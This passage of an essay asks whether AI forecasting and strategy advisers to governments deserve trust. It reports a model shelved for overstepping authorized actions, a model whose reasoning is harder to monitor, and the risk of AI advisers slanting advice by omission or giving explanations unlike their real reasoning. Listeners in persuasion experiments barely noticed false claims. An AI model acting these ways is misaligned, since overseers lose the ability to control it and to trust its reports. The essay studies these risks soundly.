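Leaders might rely on AI much more even if it never becomes a superhuman strategist. Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, doubts that AI will clearly beat trained people at political forecasting. Yet the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which he seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. This is a reader's impression, not a quotation.

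### Whether the advice deserves trust

The clearest recent warning about trust came from OpenAI's own tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what OpenAI authorized it to do. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing that month, harder to monitor.

The shelved release shows that a company can find a serious fault in a model and hold it back. It is also evidence that a more advanced model is not automatically more trustworthy. But OpenAI's test can record a model overstepping its authority because that is a visible action. A model could pass the test and still give slanted advice, for example by leaving out the best argument for a treaty, without doing anything visibly wrong.

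Monitoring its reasoning could help with that. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company earns trust by building a model whose reasoning staff can read, even though this slows its research. OpenAI, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. This finding concerns only one model, and reasoning that is harder to monitor may still reveal a plot. But if the pattern continues, governments will get their most capable AI advisers just as the best evidence of the advisers' honesty becomes weaker.

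AI forecasters explain their answers in plain language, and Hindustan Times notes that this helps persuade decision-makers. But an explanation written for the reader is different from the reasoning that produced the answer. FutureSearch's system could give excellent reasons for its 7% estimate even if it reached the number some other way.

Leaders can't rely on their own impressions either. In the persuasion experiments, listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned just as much from false claims. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners could barely tell. A government could have staff check every claim, which would catch false statements but not important facts the AI left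 out.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for. A foreign ministry that uses a company's model therefore has to trust the company as well, particularly on questions such as whether to regulate that company.

Several parts of the trusted-advisor milestone still have no accepted measure. There is no standard test of whether an AI chooses good strategies or how well it forecasts events many years away. There is also no agreed way to measure how much leaders rely on AI or whether its strategic advice is honest.
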